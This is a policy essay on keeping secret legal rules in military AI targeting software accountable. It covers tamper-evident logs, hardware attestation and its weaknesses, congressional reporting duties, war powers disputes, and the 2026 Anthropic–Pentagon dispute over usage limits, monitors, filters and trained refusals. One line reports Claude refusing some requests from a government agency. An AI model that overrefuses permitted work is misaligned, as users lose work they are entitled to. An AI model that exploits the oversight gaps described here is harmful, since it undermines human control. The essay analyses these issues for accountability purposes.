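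Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a similar system for secret court orders in surveillance cases. A judge would publish a commitment to each order along with the date its secrecy was due to end. Judges often forget to unseal orders, and the date would let the public ask for them. The system can also compute totals, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times, without revealing any individual order.

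Publishing even a commitment can reveal information. In an area with little crime, a criminal organization might change its behavior if it learned that a judge had approved some surveillance. A burst of new entries could likewise warn an enemy of an attack. The department could publish one root every week, even if nothing had changed, and add blank entries to disguise the number of changes.

An official could use this to cheat by committing to three versions of a rule, calling two of them blanks, and later opening whichever one looked best. The government should therefore have to open every commitment eventually, including the blanks.

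Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, go further by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. An agency could use their method to prove that its secret records comply with a secret rule. This could work well for a requirement such as three valid signatures on every change. It would do little for a requirement that attacks be proportionate, because someone would first have to express proportionality as a formula, which the public could not see.

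### What a log cannot prove

A log can show that an entry hasn't changed, but the entry may have been false from the start. If press reports about the Minab school are right, even a perfect log of the target database would have preserved the wrong label. Frankle and colleagues point out more generally that technology alone can't make a log match real events. They rely partly on having two parties record the same event, so that each can expose a false entry by the other, and acknowledge that this fails if both collude.

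A log also cannot prove that it is complete. It helps if the system refuses unlogged updates, but someone with enough access could disable that safeguard, and a commander could apply a new interpretation by telephone without changing any software.

The version running in the field may still differ from the one in the log. One way this can happen is through a change made when engineers convert the source code that reviewers read into the program that a computer runs. Such a change is hard to detect because converting the same code twice often gives slightly different files, since the tools may insert the time or a folder name. Reproducible builds remove these differences, so anyone who starts with the same source gets an identical file. A reviewer can then build the program independently and compare its hash with the one in the log. This works less well for a language model. Hashing its weights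 can confirm that the file is the one the testers examined, but repeating the training exactly is very difficult, and the hash doesn't show what the model will do.

Hardware attestation narrows the gap further. A chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for government agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. An auditor could confirm that the agency had loaded the approved model, scoring rules and instructions, and that nobody had altered the answer afterward. The same method could be used to verify a targeting system's thresholds and system instructions before each mission. The check would have to be repeated because, as Altmann notes, someone could load a different version soon after an inspection.

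Attestation requires trusting the chip and its maker. In 2018 researchers extracted the keys that some Intel processors used for attestation, which would have let them forge the signatures. An enemy who captures a drone can take it apart and try to extract its keys. Attestation also covers only what the chip measures, so it could miss a target list loaded after startup.

Outsiders could make a cruder check by examining wreckage. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) suggests that investigators examine crashed drones for flight logs and software to find out whether a human was in control. They might also recover the version of the rules the drone was using. Investigators couldn't count on finding this evidence, because military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

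### Who should hold the copies

The department's inspector general is the easiest choice. The office already has cleared staff and secure storage, so giving it full entries adds little risk of a leak. But a president can fire the inspector general, and the secretary can block the office's investigations of sensitive operational plans, although the inspector general must then report this to Congress.

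The congressional armed services and intelligence committees could hold the roots, since they are outside the executive branch and have secure rooms. The department would object that more readers mean more leaks, and that members might disclose a rule to embarrass the other party. To limit that risk, the committees could routinely keep only the roots, and cleared staff could read full entries on request. Unlike the reports on legal changes that statutes require, a root takes seconds to provide and involves no judgment about what to disclose.

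A court would be harder to pressure, since federal judges serve for life. Frankle and colleagues suggest that appeals courts or the Supreme Court could run the log of surveillance orders. The court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance already handles highly classified material. Its judges could hold the salts in sealed files and release them only when the secrecy expired or another judge ordered it. They might reasonably object to becoming record keepers for the military, and a judge who had stored a rule for years might seem to have accepted it.

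An allied state is the only one of these holders outside the US government, so no US official or court can order it to delete its copy. Giving it a copy also raises the strongest security objection, because even roots reveal when the log grows, and a spy in the ally's government could pass on that timing. The ally should therefore receive only weekly roots, padded with blank entries. It may also have reasons to keep quiet if its forces took part in the same operation. Governments are not used to accepting such checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) examined 128 arms control treaties and found that 40 percent of regulated weapons have no oversight.

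The department could make all four holders witnesses and require three of them to sign each root. Any two conflicting histories would then need signatures from at least two of the same holders. An urgent correction could still go ahead with one holder offline. Each holder would also need someone to act on what it received. Cloudflare had both the logs and the software to search them, but outsiders found the 12 certificates.

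## Reporting legal changes to Congress

The congressional committees that might hold copies of such a log already receive reports about some changes to the rules for using force. Federal law requires six kinds of report that could matter for military software. The president sends the frameworks reports, framework notices and war powers reports, and the defense secretary sends the rest.

| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipients | Secrecy |
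|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frameworks report**, 50 U.S.C. 1549(a) | The calendar | March 1 each year | Eight committees | Public, with an optional classified annex |
| **Notice of a framework change**, 50 U.S.C. 1549(b) | A change to the "legal and policy frameworks" for using force | 30 days after the change | The same eight | Unclassified, with an optional annex, but need not be public |
| **Directive notice**, section 251 of the 2024 defense act | A change to Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | 30 days after the change | Defense committees | Need not be public |
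| **Autonomous weapons report**, section 1066 of the 2025 act | The calendar | Yearly through 2029 | Defense committees | Need not be public |
| **Waiver notice**, 10 U.S.C. 130g | Any waiver under Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the waiver | Defense committees | Unclassified, with an optional annex, but need not be public |
| **War powers report** | Sending forces into hostilities, among other deployments | 48 hours | Leaders of both chambers | Usually public |

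The eight committees are the House and Senate committees on armed services, appropriations, foreign affairs and intelligence. The defense committees are only those on armed services and appropriations.

Section 1549 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title is the broadest of these provisions. It requires the president to give the "legal, factual, and policy" justification for each change. The yearly report must also list every group the government has decided it may attack under the 2001 law authorizing force, and describe any change to the criteria for treating someone as a lawful target or a member of such a group. Since 2019 the White House has had to publish the main part of the yearly report, but it may send the 30-day notices only to the committees. The public might therefore not learn of a change made on January 1 until March 1 of the following year, 14 months later.

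The duties tied to Directive 3000.09 are narrower. When the department changes the directive, the secretary must describe the change and explain the reasons for it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The yearly report covers approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) noted that officials had said little about this subject in public. Congress added legal reviews to the report in the 2026 defense act. For a waiver, the U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* section requires the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the secretary expects the waiver to last. The department doesn't have to publish what it sends to Congress, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it complies with these duties.

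A war powers report must explain why the president sent forces, under what legal authority, and how large and how long the president expects the operation to be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Issues*.

### Late reports and thin notices

President Trump filed the first report under section 1549 on March 12, 2018, the last day allowed. He filed the next on October 16, 2020, 229 days late. President Biden filed on March 1 in 2021, 2022 and 2023. These dates come from a footnote in the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* for 2023.

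A report can be on time and still be uninformative. On December 21, 2023, Biden notified Congress of a change concerning militias aligned with Iran. The public report for that year confirms the notice but refers readers to a classified annex instead of describing the change. Committee members with access to the annex may have learned all they needed, but nobody else could tell whether the change let US forces attack more people or fewer.

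Section 1549 most obviously covers the president's rules for killing or capturing terrorism suspects outside war zones. These rules are policy, and in several respects they are stricter than the law as the government interprets it. Presidents have replaced them three times since 2013.

| Rules | Who could be a target | Who approved strikes | When the public could read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obama, May 2013** | People posing a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans | Senior officials reviewed each target, and the president settled disagreements | August 2016, after a lawsuit |
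| **Trump, October 2017** | Members of groups covered by a plan for each country, without an individual threat to Americans | Commanders, within those plans | Spring 2021, after lawsuits |
| **Biden, October 2022** | People posing a continuing, imminent threat, with exceptions such as self-defense | Usually the president | Mid-2023, after a lawsuit |
| **Trump, January 2025** | As in 2017 | As in 2017 | The 2017 text was already public |

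Biden had suspended the 2017 rules on his first day in office, January 20, 2021, through secret interim guidance that required White House permission for most such strikes. Newspapers described the guidance in March.

All three texts required near certainty that a strike would not kill civilians. But under the 2017 rules, some country plans allowed "reasonable certainty" when the bystanders were adult men. In a targeting program, that exception would be a lower threshold for half the adult population, and a reviewer who read only the main rule would miss it.

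The White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, which announced the 2022 rules, is four paragraphs long. It promises "rigorous standards and procedures" and states that the president's main legal authorities have not changed and that strikes need the host country's consent or another basis in international law. It does not explain who must approve a strike, how certain that person must be, or how the new rules differ from the old ones. The notice may have satisfied the statute, but it lacks the detail an engineer would have needed to update a program.

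### What the White House has reported since January 2025

On January 30, 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's rules and restored his own from 2017. Notice to Congress was due within 30 days, by March 1. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), published that February, records the change but does not justify it, although the statute requires a justification in the public part. It also does not mention a notice to Congress, whereas the report for 2023 cited the one Biden had sent. The White House may have sent a notice privately.

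The report for 2025 arrived before its deadline, and its entries on the 2001 law mostly read "No change". It has no section on protecting civilians, although the department moved in 2025 to close offices that worked on civilian harm. The report for 2023 had such a section, which listed a new department instruction on the subject.

The treatment of the boat strikes is more troubling. The White House cited the president's constitutional authority and the country's right of self-defense. It did not mention OLC's memo or the claim the memo reportedly depends on, that the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Congress knew of that claim from a separate notice the administration sent in the fall of 2025. But section 1549 entitles the public to the legal justification for each change, and the public report left out the central part of the justification for the strikes.

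A timely notice might also have made a practical difference. Trump's directive authorizing force against the cartels was dated July 25, 2025. If it changed the legal and policy frameworks for using force, as seems very likely, the eight committees should have received a notice by August 24, nine days before the first strike on September 2.

Congress has few ways to enforce these duties. Courts seldom let members of Congress sue over them, and the statutes carry no penalty. Withholding money works better. In the 2026 defense act, for example, Congress withheld part of the defense secretary's travel budget until the department handed over unedited video of the boat strikes.

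### How presidents narrowed "hostilities"

A president who doesn't want to be bound by a reporting duty can also reinterpret the word that triggers it, such as "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution of 1973. Under that law, a report that forces have entered hostilities, or soon will, starts a 60-day clock. When the 60 days run out, the president must end the operation unless Congress has authorized it or extended the deadline. The president can ask for more time only to withdraw forces safely.

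Congress didn't define "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) quotes a House committee report from the time, which explains that the drafters chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict". They wanted it to cover a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was a clear danger of fighting. In a 1975 letter to Congress, the State Department's legal adviser gave a much narrower working definition, under which US units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with an enemy. Later administrations have mostly started from that definition.

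In 2011, the United States was still carrying out airstrikes in Libya when the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) thought the limit applied, but President Obama disagreed. His administration argued that the operation no longer amounted to hostilities because the mission was limited, US forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate and the US used limited means. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected this argument and approved legislation stating that the strikes, including those by drones, were hostilities. A control that relied on OLC's independence would not have been enough in this case, because the president could reject OLC's view.

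The Trump administration took the argument further for the boat strikes. It reported the first strike to Congress on September 4, 2025. By November 3, which Defense One counted as day 61, the military had announced 15 strikes that had killed 65 people. Officials then said the deadline didn't apply. One of them told the Washington Post that the law is about putting US service members in harm's way, and that the boats' crews were too far from the drones and ships to endanger anyone.

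This argument has some merit, because Congress wrote the law after Vietnam to stop presidents from sending Americans to die in wars it had not approved. But Just Security points out that the administration had reported the same kind of strike to Congress in September. The other grounds for a report, such as sending combat-equipped troops into a foreign country, plainly did not apply. A database kept by the Reiss Center on Law and Security records that the September report was not based on a substantial enlargement of forces abroad. If the strikes were hostilities in September, it is hard to explain why they no longer were by November.

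The argument matters more for autonomous weapons. If fighting counts as hostilities only when it endangers Americans, the 60-day limit weakens as weapons become safer for the side that uses them. A president could attack a country for years with drones that no American operates at close range, and the 60-day period would never begin.

### Stopping the clock on Iran

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
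| February 28 | US and Israeli strikes on Iran begin |
| March 2 | Trump reports to Congress, which starts the clock |
| April 7 | A ceasefire begins |
| May 1 | On day 60, Trump tells Congress that hostilities have "terminated" |
| July 7 | US forces strike Iran again |
| July 10 | Trump sends a new report, which starts a new clock |
| September 8 | The second 60 days run out |

The March report did not explain why Trump had acted without Congress's approval, according to Manes's *White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress* (2026). By May, a growing number of Republicans were saying the campaign should begin to wind down, according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*.

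The deadline would have been pointless if the fighting had really ended, but the navy was still blockading Iran, and a blockade is an act of war. On April 19 a US destroyer had fired on an Iranian ship and disabled it. On May 4, three days after the letter, US forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats. The next day General Caine said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. These incidents were exchanges of fire, so they met even the narrow 1975 definition of hostilities.

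Just Security notes that presidents of both parties had used similar methods. During fighting with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration treated each clash as a separate event, so the clock never reached 60 days. But US lawyers at the International Court of Justice defended the same attacks as a response to a recurring pattern. In 2014 the Obama administration filed separate reports on strikes against the Islamic State that were sometimes only days apart.

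In June 2026 both chambers of Congress approved a resolution calling on Trump to end the war in Iran, but the form they used does not go to the president for signature and so probably has no legal force. The next day the Senate rejected a binding version, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). Two Republicans who changed their votes said they wanted to leave room for negotiations. The July report was dated three days after the new strikes, so it also seems to have missed the 48-hour deadline.

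At a hearing later that month, Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, said the sequence let a president "extinguish the war powers clock" just when it became inconvenient. Hegseth answered that the president had enough authority under the Constitution, according to IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026). His answer would make any deadline irrelevant, whereas OLC accepted in 1980 that Congress may generally impose a 60-day limit.

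Murkowski also asked whether the administration would treat a vote for its $87.6 billion funding request as permission for the war. Hegseth said he would consult the department's lawyers. The War Powers Resolution forbids inferring permission from a spending law unless that law specifically authorizes the operation and states that it does so. But in 1999, during the war in Kosovo, OLC concluded that a supplemental spending law could be enough without separate authorizing language.

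The war continued after the second deadline. On September 24, PBS News' *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action* (2026) reported that more Republicans were turning against the war. In November, Anderson's *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) explained that Democrats would lack the votes to override a veto even after winning both chambers in the midterm elections. Anderson expects them to need legislation that the president can't easily refuse to sign. Congress had known about the war since its third day, so a lack of information had little to do with its failure to end the war. Notifying Congress therefore helps only if it has the power and the will to act.

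### Three software changes

To test the existing statutes, suppose the military uses a program that recommends people as targets in a campaign against an al Qaeda affiliate, and an officer approves each attack. The military then changes the program in one of three ways.

| | Lower identification threshold | Retrained model | Secret opinion loaded as a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 1549** | Arguably | Probably not | Yes, unless lawyers call it existing law |
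| **Directive notice** | No | No | No |
| **Autonomous weapons report** | No | No | No |
| **Waiver notice** | No | No | No |
| **War powers report** | No | No | Only if it leads to new hostilities |

In the first case, a command lowers the threshold for flagging someone as a fighter from 90 to 80 percent. Section 1549 covers changes to the criteria for treating a person as "functionally a member" of a group under the 2001 law. The threshold looks like such a criterion because it determines whom the program flags. The department could reply that the criterion is still membership, that the threshold only sets how strong the evidence must be, and that an officer makes the final decision. These arguments are defensible, and the official who would have to report the change would probably find them convincing.

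Retraining is harder to bring within section 1549 because it may alter a legal rule without anyone intending it. The effect could be much larger than that of a lower threshold, but the president could report the change only if someone had compared the versions before and after retraining.

The clearest case for reporting is a new secret opinion. If OLC concluded that people who sell food to the group are members of it, and engineers loaded that conclusion into the program, the government's legal position would have changed. The statute allows a classified annex, so secrecy wouldn't excuse the president from reporting the change. But lawyers could still describe the opinion as an application of the existing framework to new facts. The statute doesn't define "legal and policy frameworks" or "change", and the president decides what to report. Installing the rule wouldn't require a further report,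 even if engineers loaded an old opinion into a new program that thousands of officers use.

The reporting duties tied to Directive 3000.09 do not help in any of these cases because the program only gives advice. If the same changes were made to an autonomous weapon, the yearly report might include a new approval or legal review. But officials who wanted to avoid attention would still have a reason to call the changes minor. If they decide that a changed weapon needs a new senior review and then waive it, the secretary must tell Congress within 30 days. The secretary doesn't have to send a notice if they decide that the change is too small to need a review.

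A change that loosens a legal rule encoded in an advisory program can go unreported to Congress, because the statute on legal frameworks doesn't mention software and the statutes on autonomous weapons don't mention legal interpretation.

### The bills of 2026

On June 8, 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The bill would write into law a version of Directive 3000.09's rule that a substantially changed weapon needs a new review. It would also make the department monitor when changes to a system require another legal review, and keep records of target data and the logic behind each decision.

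The bill would exempt much of the relevant software. Most of its requirements don't apply to systems that aren't weapons, or to systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. The program in the three examples would probably be exempt. Like the directive, the bill would also exempt semi-autonomous weapons from senior review unless they could also work autonomously.

Its reporting rules apply more broadly because the exemptions don't cover them. Every six months the secretary would have to report on significant uses of AI in operations, including incidents that killed civilians, which could reveal a loosened rule after people had died. The reports would go to the judiciary committees as well as the armed services and intelligence committees. Including the judiciary committees is useful because they oversee the Justice Department, and therefore OLC, and none of the existing reports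 on frameworks, waivers or autonomous weapons has to go to them.

One provision of the bill would require the department to publish any revision of its ethical principles for AI at least 30 days before the revision took effect. The bill would not require the department to report a changed legal interpretation. If it required the same notice for new interpretations, with a classified version for the committees, Congress could object before an attack.

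The annual defense bill is more likely to pass. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal year 2027 by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk, and the Senate committee finished its version on June 10. The two chambers then had to agree on a single text. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the House committee proposed bringing mission planning under Directive 3000.09. This could indirectly narrow the reporting gap, because a waiver for planning software would then also require a notice to Congress.

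The Senate committee's provisions would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association. That principle concerns who decides on an attack. An officer could take full responsibility for every strike while relying on a list that a secret legal opinion had expanded the week before. As these two publications describe the bills, neither committee would require the department to report such an opinion when engineers load it into a system.

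Congress could close most of the gap by amending section 1549 to define a change by its effect. The definition might cover any opinion, order or software update that lets US forces attack a person or object the previous rules excluded, or lets a system recommend one as a target. Congress should put the definition in the statute itself, because presidents have been able to disregard the House committee's definition of "hostilities", which appeared only in a report.

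The main objection to notifying Congress of every update is that the committees' staff probably couldn't read all the notices. If the department retrained 50 models every week, it would send 2,600 a year. The department could send a prompt notice only when an update changed a model's answer in a test case involving civilians or protected sites, and list the other updates once a quarter. Someone outside the program office, such as the inspector general, should choose the test cases, because an office that chose its own could avoid sending any prompt notices.

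## Dividing control between AI developers and the government

The government can build a secret legal opinion into a military AI system without telling Congress. But a private company usually built the system's underlying model, and that company may be the only party outside the government that could notice. A developer can limit how customers use its model through the contract, through a safety stack (the filters, monitoring and access controls around the model) or through the model's training. In 2026 the Department of Defense and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went to court over limits that existed only in a contract, although much of the argument was about what Anthropic might do to the model.

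### Who can change each limit

| Where the limit is | Who can alter it after delivery | The government's remedy | The developer's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | Both sides by agreement; the government can also order some changes alone | End the contract | Usually a claim for money afterward, or ending the contract |
| **Safety stack** | Whoever runs it | Demand a change or buy another model | Block the use at once, if the developer runs it |
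| **Trained model** | The developer, but only by training a replacement | Reject the replacement | None for copies already delivered |

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that a contract gives a developer little protection. The government can end an ordinary federal contract whenever it chooses. A contractor who objects to how the government is using a product must usually keep working and seek compensation later, so a ruling may come months or years after the use. Many military AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual contracting rules and give a developer only the remedies it negotiated. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million, was one of these.

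The military also used Claude through Palantir's Maven software. In an arrangement like that, the limits on use may be in a commercial contract between the AI developer and the software company, and the developer may have no direct claim against the government. Even ending the contract might not stop the military from using the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

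Anthropic could not enforce its own limits by technical means. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored each request for risk, but the monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the requests or their scores.

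OpenAI describes a much stronger set of safeguards for its own Pentagon agreement. According to Tillipman, OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, it controls access and can update the filters, and its staff with security clearances stay involved. Unlike a contract term, a filter can stop a forbidden use immediately. But if the contract allows any lawful use and the filter blocks one, it is unclear which prevails.

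Limits set by training are the hardest for either side to change. Once Anthropic had delivered a version of Claude, it could not access, alter or shut down that copy. To change anything, it had to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving. The department could therefore reject a new version it disliked, but it could not easily remove a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the old one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and the agency needed Anthropic's help to fix the problem.

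### The dispute over two restrictions

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both prohibitions were in force.

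In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, in a memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days to every contract through which it buys AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering filters and trained refusals as well as contract terms.

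On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

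Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language on the morning of March 4 and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

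Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. He objected to terms stricter than the law, to Anthropic's statements in the press, and to what he called its demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, reportedly the capture of President Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

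The department denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on military operations at the time, but the department may still have objected to letting a supplier set them.

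### OpenAI's agreement and who interprets it

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post on February 27. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the deal had been "rushed". OpenAI has disclosed only parts of the contract, which allow any lawful use and then refer to existing rules on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence oversight. OpenAI says these are the laws and policies "as they exist today".

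Those four words could tie the contract to the law as it stood on a given date. But fixing the date does not determine whose interpretation of that law applies, and OpenAI has not disclosed anything showing that the contract specifies which interpretations it relies on. A later secret opinion like the boat-strike memo could still change what the contract allows.

After a public backlash, Altman announced amendments on March 2. The new language opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" could leave a large gap. If an analyst asked the system to map a foreign smuggling network and it returned profiles of 300 Americans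 who had phoned people in the network, the department could argue that it had not intended to monitor them.

Tillipman argues more broadly that the two companies mainly disagreed about who decides. Anthropic wanted prohibitions in its own words and the power to enforce them, whereas OpenAI accepted similar limits defined by law and department policy. Under an "any lawful use" term, the government decides what is lawful and acts on that decision, and the developer can object afterward. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar term for their AI contracts.

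### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had used two statutes. Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it two to one on September 25. The quotations below from its opinion come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

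| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, enacted in 2018 |
| **Who can pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What that party might do** | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" it, even without a bad motive |
| **Milder measures** | Hegseth asserted that there were none without examining any | He could choose "a clean break" |
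| **Free speech** | The government punished Anthropic for criticizing it | The government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| **Notice** | Anthropic should have received it first | Notice afterward was enough |
| **Designation** | Set aside | Upheld |

Much of the California case was about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Michael wrote in his memo that the company could "disable its technology" if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. In a sworn statement on March 17, he repeated that it might shut Claude off. A week later he discussed only the danger of future versions, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Lin found no evidence for the original claim. She also noted that department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but that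 Michael had written it while negotiating the contract.

Lin concluded that the law covers "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She doubted that the government feared sabotage, partly because officials kept discussing new work with Anthropic and, according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. But she did not order the department to keep Claude, and the department remained free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

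In the D.C. Circuit, by contrast, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but wrote that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". He had made the same point at the May hearing, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

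Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate subversion and deception, because the statute lists it alongside verbs such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

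Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a supply-chain law. The majority's reading makes nearly every AI developer a potential risk, because every developer shapes its model through training. The majority reasonably answers that Congress left it to the defense secretary to judge which risks are serious. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

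The two rulings conflict less on the statutes than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts do disagree about free speech, though Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts attacking Anthropic's politics and "rhetoric". Her ruling lifts the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling still keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain.

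On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had apparently not yet decided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

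### The case for each side

The government's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not Anthropic's executives. Amodei himself wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A usage restriction also applies in situations the developer did not foresee. For example, Directive 3000.09 allows some autonomous weapons after a senior review, but a developer's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would rule them out whatever the reviewers found.

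Commanders also need to plan with tools they can count on. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, criticizes Lin for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An officer who had to phone a company for an exception while under attack would have good reason to choose a different product. The implications of Michael's account of the December meeting are disputed, since Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a procedure like the one Michael described would be unworkable in combat.

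The fear that a developer could disable its model in combat is stronger for a cloud service than for a copy that already runs on government systems the developer cannot reach. Tillipman writes that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk of a shutdown during an operation. The contract may remove that risk, since it leaves the interpretation of the law to the government. But a company that controls access to a cloud service can usually cut it off, so by OpenAI's own description, the department may have accepted more technical dependence than it had with Anthropic.

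Developers argue that they are responsible for whether their product works. Amodei told the department that Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer would warn an air force against a legal maneuver that could break the wing. This argument supports a temporary limit that the developer lifts when the model improves. The department also tests models itself, so the two sides could settle much of the disagreement by agreeing on a test and a passing score.

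Amodei also argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold location records for ten million Americans. Human analysts could follow perhaps a few hundred of them, so the shortage of analysts protected everyone else. A language model could summarize all ten million people's movements every day without any change in the law.

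This is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide what the new law should be. It also gives the company a reason to decline the work, which the government accepts it may do. It is harder to say what the government may do to a company that declines. Losing a contract is an ordinary business risk, but Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 alone, and trade associations for other contractors said their members feared similar treatment. Developers that have seen this happen are less likely to object when they notice a rule being loosened.

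### A secret opinion that loosens a targeting rule

In the earlier example, a secret OLC opinion treats people who sell food to an armed group as members of it. The department wants its software to recommend them as targets, and an officer still approves each attack. The table compares a government copy of Claude under Anthropic's old terms, OpenAI's agreement as the company describes it, and a model that the department runs by itself under an "any lawful use" contract.

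| | Anthropic's old terms | OpenAI's agreement | Department runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would the developer know?** | Probably not | Perhaps, if cleared staff noticed | No |
| **Could it object under the contract?** | No, since neither restriction applies | It could argue that the law has not changed | No |
| **Would anything stop the change?** | Only a refusal by the model | Perhaps a filter, until someone removed it | Only a refusal by the model |

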